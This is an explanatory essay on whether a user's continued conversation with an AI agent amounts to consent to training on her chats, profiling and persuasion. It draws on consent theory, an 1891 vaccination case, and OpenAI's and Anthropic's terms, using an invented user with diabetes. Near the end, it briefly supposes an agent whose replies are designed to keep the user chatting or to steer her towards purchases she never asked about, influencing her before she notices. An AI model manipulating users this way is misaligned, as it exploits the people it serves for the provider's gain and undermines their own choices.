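# Is Continuing to Talk to an AI Agent Meaningful Consent to Its Data Use and Influence?

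## What would continuing to talk have to do to count as consent?

SmarterChild was a chatbot that the startup ActiveBuddy launched in June 2001 on instant-messaging services such as AOL Instant Messenger. People added it to their contact lists, next to their friends, and could ask it for the weather, stock quotes or sports scores. Hsu (2025) reports in *SmarterChild*, a short history for the Computer History Museum, that 97% of users, many of them teenagers, talked to it just for fun, and that it had more than 17 million users at its height. ActiveBuddy also built bots for brands that wanted to promote magazines, films and albums.

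Whether SmarterChild's users agreed to what the company did with their messages is an early version of a question that now concerns every AI agent. An AI agent here means any conversational AI system, including one that remembers its user or acts for her through her email and other accounts. *SmarterChild, AI Training Data, and the Consent Nobody Gave*, by the Ontario law firm Barbarian Law, sets out the argument that the users did agree, but rejects most of it. The argument is that users added SmarterChild themselves and chose to send each message and stay for each reply. Lawyers call this implied consent, or consent by conduct, which is agreement that others infer from what a person does, without any words of agreement. The firm argues that conduct signals agreement only to what a reasonable person would take it to mean.

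ActiveBuddy made a similar defence, describing its bots as "a fully opt-in, pull model", in which the user starts every exchange and the company pushes nothing at her. Steeves and Kerr were unconvinced in their mid-2000s article, *Virtual Playgrounds and Buddybots*. The company logged conversations and used the logs to build profiles of users. It also hoped that users would come to treat its bots as friends and take their product recommendations as they would a friend's. Steeves and Kerr thought that most users didn't know about the logging and would have refused it if they had, but they didn't measure this.

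The friendship strategy may have worked. ActiveBuddy built a bot for the teen magazine ELLEgirl with the personality of a sixteen-year-old girl. *IM Marketing Picks up Steam* (2002) reports that the magazine's staff credited the bot with raising site traffic by 83% from January to February. The bot ran for only the last ten days of February, so the staff seem to have overstated its effect.

According to Hsu, ActiveBuddy's staff wrote all of SmarterChild's replies by hand, and the program chose among them by matching key words. Barbarian Law is therefore wrong to say that the teenagers' chats taught SmarterChild's engine how people talk. The program could store a user's name and recognised people who came back, but it didn't learn from conversations in the way that today's systems can, so continued use now has to justify more than it did in 2001.

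### What consent does

Consent is an act by which a person permits something that would otherwise wrong them. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, gives the example of a traveller who takes a friend's car, which violates the friend's right unless the friend has agreed. Renzo adds that taking the car could still be wrong even with the friend's consent, for example if the trip is trivial and the friend's family needs the car that week. Similarly, a company could have perfect consent from its users and still treat them badly.

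Consent is valid when it succeeds in giving permission. Philosophers usually require that the person was competent to decide, had enough information and was free to refuse. Richard Pettigrew's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes a patient who signs the form for a risky operation because her family has threatened to cut her off if she doesn't. A surgeon who knows about the threat does wrong by operating, even though the patient signed.

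A. John Simmons gives a longer list in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998). He excludes agreements with unacceptable content, such as an agreement to become a slave, and he requires that the person *intend* to give consent and so to change what others may do. The intention requirement makes it harder to base consent on continued use, which means sending an agent further messages, or returning to it, after the first exchange or after its terms change. Someone who sends a second message usually intends to get another answer rather than to give consent.

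The information requirement may be easier to meet than it sounds. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, argue that a person has to understand only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to, in the sense that she and the other party share an understanding of what that party may now do. She needn't know every fact or foresee every consequence. This account helps companies, because a user can agree to let one train a language model on her words without understanding how the model works. But a user who doesn't realise that she is consenting to anything hasn't given valid consent, however much she knows about the technology.

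Express consent uses words or a direct sign, such as a signature or a raised hand. Consent by conduct, which philosophers often call tacit consent, needs neither. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a patient sees the needle and silently stretches out her arm. This works because she and the nurse share a convention about what the gesture means. Where no convention makes silence a sign of agreement, critics regard presuming consent from it as fraudulent. It is much less clear that users and companies share a convention about what a follow-up question to a chatbot means.

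Hypothetical consent is a claim about what a person would have agreed to, so nobody gives it. Doctors rely on it when they treat an unconscious accident victim, and Simmons accepts that use because the victim would have consented if she could. He thinks most other appeals to hypothetical consent are really arguments that an arrangement is a good one. Unlike the doctors, a company can ask its users before it trains on their conversations. If it defends the training by saying they would have agreed, it is arguing that the arrangement is a good one.

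### One user and three practices

Marta, an invented user, is an adult who knows that the AI agent she talks to is a machine. She has a free account and has never opened its terms or changed its settings. She asks the agent for a lamb stew recipe. Several weeks later, a doctor tells her she has type 2 diabetes. She opens the same thread, because the recipe is there, and asks whether she can still eat the stew. The conversation moves on to the diagnosis, how badly she has been sleeping, and what the treatment will cost. Then she asks which glucose meter to buy, and she buys the one the agent recommends.

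Her continued use might permit the provider, the company that runs the agent and holds the data, to do three separate things.

- **Collection and reuse.** The provider keeps her words and puts them to further purposes, such as training later models.
- **Profiling.** The provider infers facts about her from her data. She stated her diagnosis outright, but a system could also work out from her questions that she is anxious or short of money, which she never mentioned.
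- **Persuasion.** The agent's replies change what she believes, wants or does, in this case which meter she buys.

Each of these can happen without the others. An agent can talk someone into a purchase in a chat that the provider immediately deletes. A provider can train a model on conversations without compiling a file on anyone, or compile a file on someone without ever trying to sell them anything.

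Permission for one practice therefore doesn't carry over to the rest. In Millum and Bromwich's example, a patient who lets her doctor draw blood hasn't allowed the doctor to hug her. Philosophers use "scope" for the set of actions that a given consent permits. Someone who defends continued use as consent has to show, for each practice, that Marta's messages permit it or that it needs no permission.

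They may well need none in some cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, medicine demands robust consent for some interventions and very little for others. The requirement tends to be stricter when the risk is higher, the affected part of the body is more private, or the practitioner has more conflicts of interest and less supervision. If something similar holds for conversations, casual conduct might be enough for Marta's question about the stew and too little for her question about the diagnosis, even though she typed and pressed enter both times.

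Persuasion can also change the wishes behind a person's later consent. Pettigrew argues that consent can be less than fully effective when it rests on preferences formed under unjust social pressure, even if those preferences are genuine. He is discussing pressure from families and societies, and it's an open question whether an agent's advice ever resembles it.

### Where a message goes

Suppose that Marta's agent is ChatGPT, whose maker, OpenAI, documents the path of a message in some detail. Other providers' arrangements differ.

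When she asks for the recipe, the software splits her text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model is a very large set of numbers, with code that interprets them. As OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains, it produces the reply by repeatedly predicting a likely next word, with some randomness in the choice. When she returns weeks later, the software normally supplies earlier messages from the thread along with the new one, so the agent can tell which stew she means. None of this changes the model. If the provider deleted everything once she had her answer, there would be little to discuss about data use, though the advice about the meter would still have affected her.

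OpenAI keeps conversations on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere. If Marta deletes the thread, the company removes it within 30 days, unless it has already unlinked the text from her account or has to keep it for security or legal reasons. A limited number of staff and contractors may read conversations to investigate abuse, answer support requests, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve the models.

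Memory is a separate feature that saves details from one conversation and supplies them in others, so Marta's diabetes might come up months later when she asks for help with a holiday. The software gives the model the saved details along with her question, without changing the model's numbers.

Training does change the model's numbers. The developer adjusts them slightly so that the model better predicts the words in a mass of example text. OpenAI says the model keeps no copies of the text. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, conversations from personal accounts are used for training unless the user turns this off, so Marta's can be among the examples. Turning it off protects only "new conversations", so if Marta did so the day after she wrote about her diagnosis, that message would not be protected.

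OpenAI shows ads to users of its Free and Go plans. It matches ads to users itself and doesn't share conversations with advertisers. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI explains that it chose ads by comparing them with the topic of the user's conversation and her past chats, and that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. A user who turns personalisation off still gets ads that fit the current thread, so an ad for a casserole dish could appear beside a conversation about stew. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* described a version in August 2026 in which OpenAI asks users to opt in before it draws on their wider activity.

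So the same company seeks express consent for one use of a conversation, at least in that version, and relies on a default setting for another. It also separates the practices when it describes training, which it says is meant to develop the model's abilities, not to build profiles of individuals or personalise ads to them. If its promise about ads holds, no advertiser influenced the advice that sent Marta to a particular meter, but that advice was still persuasion.

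### What binds her and what she has permitted

"Did Marta consent?" can be a legal question or a moral one. The legal question is whether a court would hold her to the provider's terms or treat her conduct as permission. The moral question is whether she actually permitted what the provider did. An old Massachusetts case shows how the answers can differ.

Mary O'Brien sailed from Queenstown to Boston as an emigrant. Boston's quarantine officers would detain or vaccinate emigrants who arrived without a certificate of protection against smallpox. On board, about 200 women lined up before the ship's surgeon, who looked for vaccination marks on their arms. O'Brien told him she had been vaccinated before but it had left no mark. He said he would vaccinate her again. She held up her arm, and he vaccinated her. She used his certificate to get ashore and then sued for assault.

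The plaintiff lost *O'Brien v. Cunard S.S. Co.* in 1891. Knowlton wrote for the court that if her behaviour indicated consent, the surgeon was justified "whatever her unexpressed feelings may have been". The surgeon could judge only by what she did, and she had done nothing to show that she objected.

Suppose O'Brien never meant to agree, and raised her arm only because she thought the surgeon had already decided. The judgment would still stand, but it's hard to argue that she permitted the vaccination. Philosophers disagree about whether consent is only a state of mind or must also be communicated. As Renzo describes them, both views require the state of mind, which is missing here. The surgeon may still be blameless. Millum and Bromwich discuss a doctor who has no reason to suspect that her patient has misunderstood, and they find it plausible that she does nothing wrong by going ahead,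 whether or not the patient's consent was valid.

A court deciding Marta's case could likewise look at what the provider showed her and what she did next, and might find that enough. But whether she permitted anyone to train a model on her diagnosis also depends on what she understood and meant when she reopened a thread about stew. The provider has a weaker excuse than the surgeon, who had a queue of 200 women and a raised arm to go by. The provider designs the screen Marta types into, so it can ask her permission there.

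## When does what a person does count as consent?

Governments rarely ask people for permission to govern them. Philosophers worked out much of the theory of consent by conduct while arguing about whether people who never promised to obey a government have still agreed to obey it.

### Highways and ships

In "Of the Beginning of Political Societies", a chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that anyone who owns or uses any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to its laws. Owning land counts as consent, and so does taking "a lodging only for a week", travelling on the highway or, in effect, just being in the country. A company makes a similar claim when it tells people that by using its service they accept its terms.

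Locke limited tacit consent. The obligation it creates "begins and ends with the enjoyment", so a landowner who has consented only tacitly may sell his land and leave. A foreigner who lives quietly under a government all his life still doesn't become a member of that society, because membership takes an express promise. If a chatbot user's consent worked this way, she would have to follow the provider's rules only while she used the service. That suits rules about abuse or payment better than it suits training, because the changes training makes to the model remain after she closes her account. The provider could answer that it made those changes while she was still enjoying the service, and Locke doesn't settle the question.

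David Hume replied in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that a man can consent in this way only if he thinks the matter depends on his choice. People born under a government mostly believe that they owe it allegiance by birth, so they aren't choosing anything when they stay. Hume also doubted that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives on each day's wages is free to leave. He wrote that we might as well claim that a man who was carried onto a ship asleep freely consents to the captain's rule by staying aboard, though he could leave only by leaping into the ocean.

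Marta, the invented user with the stew recipe and the diabetes diagnosis, is much better off than the man on the ship. She chose to start using the agent and can close the tab, though leaving may be harder for someone who relies on an agent every day. She is more like the foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its prince, government and laws, which Hume called "the truest tacit consent of this kind". But unlike the foreigner, she didn't learn the terms beforehand, and she has never opened them.

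Hume wasn't entirely consistent about people with no alternative. An instructor at Pomona College compares the ship with a case from Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, in which a dangerously wounded man promises to pay a surgeon to cure him. Hume thinks the man has to pay, even though he would die if he refused, but wouldn't have to keep a similar promise to a robber. Hume's reason is that holding people to the first kind of promise serves the public and holding them to the second doesn't. By that standard, whether continued use should count as consent depends partly on what would happen if everyone treated it that way. Providers would have more data to improve their models with, and very little reason to ask users for explicit consent.

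### Silence in a boardroom

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, agrees with Hume about governments but thinks real tacit consent is common elsewhere. In his example, Chairman Jones ends a board meeting by announcing that the next one will be on Tuesday at 8:00 instead of the usual Thursday, and that attendance will be mandatory. He asks for objections and nobody speaks. The members have consented to the new time as fully as if they had shouted "aye".

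Simmons thinks silence has this effect only under five conditions:

1. The situation makes it perfectly clear that consent is appropriate, and the person is aware of this. She has to be awake and following what is going on.
2. There is a definite period, of reasonable length, in which people may object, and she knows how to do it.
3. It is clear to her when that period ends.
4. The way of objecting is reasonable and reasonably easy.
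5. Objecting wouldn't have extremely bad consequences for her.

Without the first three, her silence might mean only that she was confused. The other two deal with pressure. If Jones required objectors to cut off an arm at the elbow, he would violate both. If members traditionally had to object by doing a perfect back handspring, that would violate only the fourth. If Jones were also the local magistrate and jailed anyone who objected, he would violate the fifth. Simmons does allow some pressure. Members who keep quiet because Jones makes them nervous, or because he might not give them a lift to the station, have still consented. He also drops the conditions for anyone who confirms that she meant her silence as consent. Governments seldom seek such confirmation, but a provider could get it by asking one question.

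Simmons thinks Locke mistook acts that only "imply" consent for consent itself. Simmons uses that phrase, a bit confusingly, for three kinds of act that aren't consent. The first kind shows that a person would have agreed if someone had asked. The second makes it irrational for her to refuse, as when she lectures at length on why only an idiot would refuse to consent to the government. The third creates the same duty that consent would have created. For example, someone who joins a baseball game has to accept the umpire's decisions, perhaps because she benefits from the game, even if joining wasn't a way of agreeing to them.

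Defenders of continued use often rely on implied consent in this sense. "She wouldn't have minded", for example, appeals to hypothetical consent. Another argument is that people who enjoy a model trained on other people's conversations ought to contribute their own. That may be a good argument, but it is about fairness rather than consent, and it applies just as much to a user who has turned training off.

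### Consenting without meaning to

Locke's traveller on the highway doesn't mean to agree to anything. Simmons calls the suggestion that binding consent can be unintentional "a patent absurdity", and the philosopher Joel Feinberg also called it absurd. If they're right, continuing to talk to an AI agent almost never counts as consent to its data use.

Edward, in *Unintentional Consent*, quotes both of them and disagrees. He changes the boardroom example so that one member is daydreaming when the chairman makes his announcement and invites objections. When this member later complains, the others might well tell him that he consented by not objecting, so he has to be there. Edward sees nothing in the meaning of "consent" that proves them wrong. He thinks we don't need a requirement of intention to stop other people from too easily gaining rights over our time, bodies and property, because a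 requirement of responsibility would protect us well enough. A person would consent only if she was responsible for giving the sign, as the daydreamer was, since he was capable of listening.

Edward adds that intentionally consenting once can make it possible to consent later without intending to. New board members might sign a contract under which silence after a clear proposal counts as agreement, whatever the silent member intends. A member who daydreams while the chairman proposes a Tuesday meeting could then consent to it by staying silent, though the contract never mentioned it. Companies attempt the same thing when their terms of service treat continued use as acceptance of future changes. This works only if the user really consented to the original terms, which is doubtful if she never read them, and if the company announces each change as clearly as the chairman announced the meeting.

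The daydreamer may not have consented, though. He has to turn up on Tuesday either way, but the reason may be that board members owe it to each other to pay attention in meetings. The reason matters for Marta because she doesn't owe it to her provider to keep checking its settings page.

Puryear (2019) gives the most complete defence of Locke's conclusion in *Consent by Residence*. He argues that most adults in liberal democracies consent to the state's lawful actions by living there. On a visit to Barbados, he saw a sign outside the port terminal warning that anyone who entered was consenting to "screening or inspection". He went in to reach the streets of Bridgetown. He wasn't trying to permit a search or to communicate permission, but it would have been silly to complain on those grounds if an officer had searched him. He concludes that a person can consent without intending to, as long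 as she acts voluntarily and knows that her act will count as consent.

*Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* describes a similar case from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in which people walk past a notice of a park's rules as they go in to enjoy themselves. Raz concludes that consent requires the person to believe, rather than intend, that her action will change what someone else may or must do. This requirement is easier to meet than Simmons's, but Marta doesn't meet it either if she never thinks about her data.

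Puryear requires even less when people consent by doing nothing. A host tells his guests that they may stay as late as they like, but that anyone who stays past ten agrees to let him charge their credit card towards the cleaning. One guest hears this, gets caught up in a conversation and is still there at 10:30. Puryear thinks the host may charge her, even though she meant to leave before ten. This is probably the best analogy for someone who defends treating continued use as consent. It works better for a company than for a state, because the host sets conditions on the use of his own house. A provider owns its service in much the same way, but it's doubtful that a state owns a country like that.

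But the host made an announcement, and the terminal had a sign. Puryear accepts that without the sign he would have had a valid complaint, unless he could have been expected to know the rule anyway. Nobody puts up a sign telling residents that they consent by staying, so he has to argue that they should work it out. They know that visitors to another country submit to its laws, and he thinks they can easily infer that people who stay in their own country do the same.

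In a 1993 book, Simmons had already rejected a similar argument by the philosopher Harry Beran, arguing that ordinary people don't act as if they join an association when they come of age. But as Puryear points out, Simmons concedes in the same book that a man who orders food in a restaurant without realising he'll have to pay is committed to paying if his ignorance is inexcusable. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forms and conditions* (1998), Simmons likewise excuses only people who are "non-negligently ignorant" of crucial facts. So the two sides are closer than the word "absurdity" suggests, and they mostly disagree about how much people can be blamed for not knowing.

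Puryear also answers Hume's ship example, using Locke's case of a man who wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see. The man stays willingly, although he couldn't leave if he tried. Puryear guesses that fewer than 10% of people in the United States would rather live elsewhere but can't, so on his view nearly everyone else stays voluntarily. He makes an exception for people who want to stay only because someone has manipulated them in a way that bypasses their reason, such as brainwashing. This exception could matter more for users of an AI agent than for patriotic Americans, if the agent's own replies produced the users' wish to keep talking.

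### A state of mind or a signal

These disputes stem from a disagreement about what consent is. On the mental view, consent is an attitude, such as intending that another person do something, and it releases that person from their duty even if they never find out. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) defend this view in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*. They accept that a promise has to be communicated but think consent doesn't. On the behavioural view, an attitude isn't enough. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, holds that consent always requires public behaviour, which must communicate the consent to the other person when the stakes are high.

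Suppose Marta has decided that her neighbour can use her bicycle but hasn't told him, and he takes it. On the mental view, he hasn't violated her right, though he is to blame if he had no reason to think she agreed. On the behavioural view, he has violated her right.

Now suppose Marta keeps typing without thinking about her data. On the mental view, she hasn't consented to training, because she has no attitude towards it. She might not care, but a person can be indifferent to something without permitting it. Another user, who knows about the training and thinks "fine, go ahead", has consented, even if she types and clicks exactly what Marta does. The provider can't tell these two users apart, so it doesn't know which of its users it is wronging.

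On the behavioural view, Marta's messages count as consent only if they express permission, and they do that only if she and the provider both treat carrying on as a way of giving it. It also isn't enough that the other user privately thinks "fine". Renzo describes this view as requiring a signal as well as the state of mind, which makes it harder for providers to satisfy than the mental view.

In *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, Keiser (2022) argues for a third option, that there is more than one kind of consent. That wouldn't help the provider, because Marta has neither formed the attitude nor expressed it. The provider needs a view closer to Edward's or Puryear's, on which Marta can give permission by doing something whose significance she should have recognised.

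Even when someone has clearly consented, it may be unclear what she has permitted. *The Scope of Consent* (Dougherty, 2021) argues that this depends on evidence. Dougherty regards consent as behaviour that expresses a person's will about how someone else is to act, and either a permission or a request can do this. Her consent covers an action if the evidence sufficiently supports interpreting her as meaning to allow it. That evidence includes conventions, the context of the conversation and what the other person knows about her. It also includes whatever he would have learned from enquiries he ought to have made, so he can't widen her consent by deliberately not asking.

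When Marta asks whether she can still eat the stew, her question is overwhelming evidence that she wants the system to process her message and reply. She presumably also wants it to use her earlier messages in the thread. A training setting that she left on is weak evidence that she wants her messages used for training, because it would also be on if she had never heard of it. The provider could find out by asking her or a sample of users like her. Dougherty's principle doesn't by itself determine how much a company should ask its users, but the company should presumably ask more when the data is a diagnosis than when it is a recipe.

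### What the law looks at

Courts can't observe attitudes, so they rely heavily on what a reasonable person would infer from behaviour. American tort lawyers distinguish actual consent (real willingness) from apparent consent (behaviour that someone else reasonably takes for willingness). In an abstract reproduced by LexBlog (2026), Kenneth Simons argues that disputes about the scope of consent persist partly because people confuse the different categories. If Mary O'Brien was secretly unwilling when she held up her arm to the ship's surgeon, her consent was only apparent, but the Massachusetts court thought apparent consent was enough.

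The court considered the circumstances as well as her raised arm. Notices around the ship, in various languages, explained the quarantine rules and offered vaccination by the surgeon. According to Knowlton's opinion, O'Brien understood from talking to the other women that the surgeon was going to vaccinate them. She stood about 15 feet away and watched him vaccinate the women who had no mark. So she knew what he was about to do and could see that being vaccinated would get her a card to show at quarantine.

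Irish Echo's *A 19th century Irish anti-vax case* adds that Cunard had a financial reason to vaccinate, since it would otherwise have had to pay for a fourteen-day quarantine or a passage back to Ireland. Poor passengers also saved the 25 cents that the port physician charged. Cunard's savings played no part in the judgment, and probably shouldn't have, because a company can profit from an act that its customer has really permitted. But they are a reason to be careful about a company's reading of an ambiguous gesture. Marta's gesture is much more ambiguous than O'Brien's, because O'Brien could watch from 15 feet away as the passengers ahead of her were vaccinated, while Marta can't see the provider train a model on other users' conversations.

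Contract law has a similar rule. Open Casebook's *Assent* reproduces section 19 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that courts often follow. Under that section, people can show assent by words, by other acts or by failing to act. A person's conduct counts only if she intends to engage in it and "knows or has reason to know" that the other party may infer assent from it. Conduct that meets these conditions can show assent even if she doesn't in fact assent.

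The phrase "has reason to know" serves much the same purpose as Puryear's point about what people can be expected to know. Marta certainly intends to send her messages, but whether she has reason to know that the provider may take them as agreement to anything more depends largely on what was on her screen. American courts have ruled on that question for many websites.

Other parts of American law require much less for consent. *Personal Jurisdiction's Aberrant Theory of Consent* (2025) criticizes the rules on when a court has power over a defendant. The Supreme Court has treated a corporate registration statute as a source of consent to that power. Under the current rules, this consent can be unintentional, uninformed and irrevocable, and can rest on inaction. Using the word "consent" doesn't show that the company permitted anything, even if judges have good reasons to want it to answer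 to a state's courts.

### Marta and the five conditions

Simmons's conditions for people who stay silent apply to Marta even though she is typing, because her messages never mention training or profiling. She is as silent on those subjects as the board members, so a provider that claims her consent is relying on her failure to object. The table assumes that she uses ChatGPT with the default settings.

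| Simmons's condition | Answering her | Training | Profiling | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She knows her consent is at issue | Yes, she is asking for a reply | No, nothing in the chat raises it | No, she can't see the inferences | Only for advice she asks for |
| She has time to object and knows how | Yes, until she presses enter | Partly, there is a setting she has never opened | Partly, she could turn off personalised ads | Only if she notices the influence |
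| She knows when it is too late | Yes, when she presses enter | No | No | No, a reply may sway her as she reads it |
| Objecting is easy | Yes, she just doesn't send it | Yes, once she finds the setting | Only for some uses | She can ignore advice, but has no switch for influence |
| Objecting costs her little | Yes, only the answer | Yes, she keeps the service | Yes, where there is a setting | Usually, though she may lose good advice |

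Answering Marta's question easily passes the test for tacit consent. The test is hardly needed here, because by asking for an answer she also asked the system to process her message. She would contradict herself if she asked about the stew and then complained that the system had read her question.

The first condition is the hardest for training to meet. A defender's best reply, drawn from Puryear, is that any adult who uses a free chatbot should realise by now that the company may learn from her conversations, just as a restaurant customer should realise that there will be a bill. This is somewhat persuasive, and will become more so as the practice becomes better known. But restaurants all charge for food, whereas providers differ in what they do with conversations, so experience with one agent is a poor guide to the next. Marta would also have to realise that carrying on counts as *agreeing*,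 since people who walk down a street they know has pickpockets don't thereby consent to theft.

Training's failure to meet the third condition mostly follows from its failure to meet the first. Turning the setting off protects only new conversations, so a user has to decide before she sends each message. That deadline is clear to her if she knows there is something to decide. The provider could fix both failures by asking her once, in plain words, before her first message.

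Profiling is harder to repair, because the provider may not infer that Marta is short of money until months after she asked what her treatment would cost. The strongest reply is that the provider doesn't need her consent to draw conclusions. A pharmacist who hears her ask for the cheapest meter will guess something about her budget, and he doesn't wrong her by guessing. That seems right, but the pharmacist only guesses. It's much less clear that a company can store its guess and use it to choose what to show her without her consent.

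The defender's best argument about persuasion is that Marta asked for it. She wanted to know which meter to buy, so she wanted the AI's reply to affect what she bought, and on Dougherty's account a request is one way of consenting. This argument works well for honest advice about glucose meters, but not for a reply that the provider has designed to keep her chatting or to steer her towards something she never asked about. She could object to that kind of influence only after noticing it, and by then it might already have worked.

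## What do the companies say users accept by carrying on?

Puryear's Barbados example depends on the sign outside the port terminal, and an AI provider's closest equivalent is its terms of service. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, contain the sentence "By using our Services, you agree to these Terms." OpenAI promises at least 30 days' notice, by email or in the product, of changes that materially harm users' position. Other changes take effect as soon as it posts them on its website. Someone who doesn't agree to a change "must stop using our Services".

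Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover its agent Claude, are about as broad. A person agrees to them by accessing the service, and agrees to new terms by continuing to access it after Anthropic posts them or otherwise tells her about them, even if she hasn't seen the post. So under both companies' terms, a user who comes back for a second recipe has accepted any changes made to the terms since the first.

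OpenAI makes one exception. Its terms send most disputes to private arbitration instead of a court, but a user can reject this within 30 days of opening her account by filling in a form. She can reject later updates to the arbitration rules in the same way and keep using ChatGPT under the last version she agreed to. This is close to Simmons's example of Chairman Jones asking the board for objections. It also shows that a company can run a chatbot while letting individual users refuse a change, though OpenAI doesn't offer this for its terms in general.

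Most of the detail about data is in the companies' privacy policies, so the table combines the terms with OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) and the summaries of changes in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | 1 January 2026 | 8 October 2025 |
| Date of privacy policy | 10 September 2026 | 8 July 2026 |
| What counts as agreeing | Using the service | Accessing the service |
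| How new terms take effect | After 30 days' notice if they materially harm users' position, otherwise on posting | On posting or other notice, for anyone who carries on |
| Training on chats | On unless the user turns it off | Users choose, but the 2025 pop-up showed the setting already on |
| Advertising | Personalised ads on the Free and Go plans, subject to settings | No ads in Claude |
| What opting out of training leaves untouched | Conversations from before the user opted out | Models already trained, training already under way, rated chats and chats flagged for safety |

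### A policy outside the agreement

OpenAI's terms refer users to the privacy policy but add that "it does not form part of these Terms". A later clause makes the terms and any service-specific terms the entire agreement between the user and the company.

This matters because the two documents cover different practices. The Terms of Use cover training. They allow OpenAI to use conversations to develop and improve its services, and they include instructions for opting out. They don't mention advertising. OpenAI describes its personalised ads, and the data it receives from advertisers, in the privacy policy. If a court held that Marta accepted all of the terms when she asked about her stew, she would have accepted the clause about training. OpenAI would still have to show that she had agreed to the advertising in some other way, or that it didn't need her agreement.

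A company may well prefer to argue that its privacy policy only announces what it does and doesn't claim that anyone has agreed to it. European law offers several grounds for using data besides consent. But a company that makes this argument can't also cite the policy as proof of what users accepted.

The separation also disadvantages users. OpenAI's promise of 30 days' notice applies to changes to the terms, so it doesn't obviously cover a new use of data that appears only in the privacy policy. The policy also contains reassurances, such as that OpenAI doesn't process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users. Marta might care about that reassurance because of her diagnosis, but she would find it harder to argue that it was part of her contract.

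OpenAI hasn't always distinguished between agreeing to its terms of use and agreeing to its privacy policy. In *Terms of Use and Privacy Policy updates*, a notice about changes that took effect on 31 January 2024, OpenAI told users that by continuing they were agreeing to both. Two weeks later, it used almost the same sentence for European users but mentioned only the terms. This may just be loose drafting. Still, if continuing meant agreeing to the privacy policy in Ohio but not in Ireland, the difference came from OpenAI's wording, because users in both places were doing the same thing.

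### Advice at the user's own risk

In their terms, both companies make users responsible for the agent's influence on them, and neither asks users to permit persuasion. OpenAI's users agree to evaluate ChatGPT's output for accuracy, not to treat it as a substitute for professional advice, and to use it at their "sole risk". Anthropic tells its users not to rely on Claude's output without independently confirming it.

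Accepting a risk is different from permitting someone to create it. A skier who signs a waiver accepts that she might fall, but she hasn't allowed the resort's staff to push her. These clauses might stop Marta from complaining about an unintentional error in the agent's advice on glucose meters. They'd be a poor defence for a provider that had designed the advice to steer her towards an expensive meter.

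OpenAI's terms also forbid using output about a person to make medical or other important decisions about them. The clause is probably aimed at users such as employers and insurers, but read literally, it might also forbid Marta, who has diabetes, from using the answer to decide what to eat, which is why she asked.

### Anthropic asks its users

Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if the user had opted in, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), a memo for a project that tracks changes to companies' terms. On 28 August 2025, the company announced new terms in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (Anthropic, 2025). It required users to choose a training setting rather than treating their next message as agreement. New users would choose when they signed up, and existing users would choose through a pop-up. Existing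 users originally had until 28 September to respond, which Anthropic extended to 8 October. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

A user who ignored the pop-up lost access until she answered it; her silence didn't enroll her in training. Some accounts of the change get this slightly wrong. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* reported that anyone who failed to opt out by the deadline would be allowing training, and University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026) warned about users who "don't catch this change".

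The bigger problem was how Anthropic asked for permission. According to The Decoder, the pop-up had a large black "Accept" button, a faint "Not now" button, and a small training toggle that was already on. A user who clicked "Accept" without noticing the toggle both agreed to the new terms and allowed training. The Decoder calls this a dark pattern, a design that steers people into choices they might not otherwise make.

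The pop-up was still much better than relying on continued use. It gave users a definite period in which to object, and they could refuse training and keep the service. The only one of Simmons's conditions in doubt is that the person knows her consent is at issue, since someone in a hurry might think she was accepting a routine update. Anthropic couldn't tell her apart from a user who read everything and was glad to help. It could have distinguished them by leaving the toggle unset, or by offering "yes" and "no" buttons of the same size.

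Users who left the toggle on also agreed to let Anthropic keep their chats in its training systems for up to five years, in a de-identified form. The existing 30-day retention period still applied to users who refused training. Users who allow training can still delete a conversation, and Anthropic then won't use it in future training.

### Reopening an old thread

The new arrangement applied only to "new or resumed" chats, so an old conversation stayed out of training if its user never returned to it. But Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists "the entire related conversation" among the data the company may use. Together, these rules imply that one new message in an old conversation can bring the whole thread into training.

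Suppose Marta's agent is Claude. She asks for the stew recipe in July 2025, and in October she clicks "Accept" with the toggle on. Anthropic can't yet train on the recipe request. In November she reopens the thread to ask whether she can still eat the stew, and Anthropic may then train on both messages.

That hardly matters when the earlier message is about lamb, but it would matter more if she had mentioned her diagnosis first. Suppose she described it in July, when Anthropic trained only on the chats of users who had opted in, and returned to the same thread in November for a recipe. Asking for the recipe would make her diagnosis available for training.

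Anthropic could fairly reply that its announcement used the word "resumed" and that a model can't learn much from half a conversation. But on Dougherty's account, the scope of Marta's consent depends on the evidence about what she meant to allow, and a request for a recipe is very weak evidence that she meant to allow training on a diagnosis she typed four months earlier. The company could get better evidence by showing a short warning when someone who has allowed training reopens a thread from before the change.

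Turning the setting off later would help her only partly. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says the company will stop using her stored chats in future training runs, but they will remain in runs that have already started and in models it has already trained. This is better than OpenAI's setting, which protects only new conversations.

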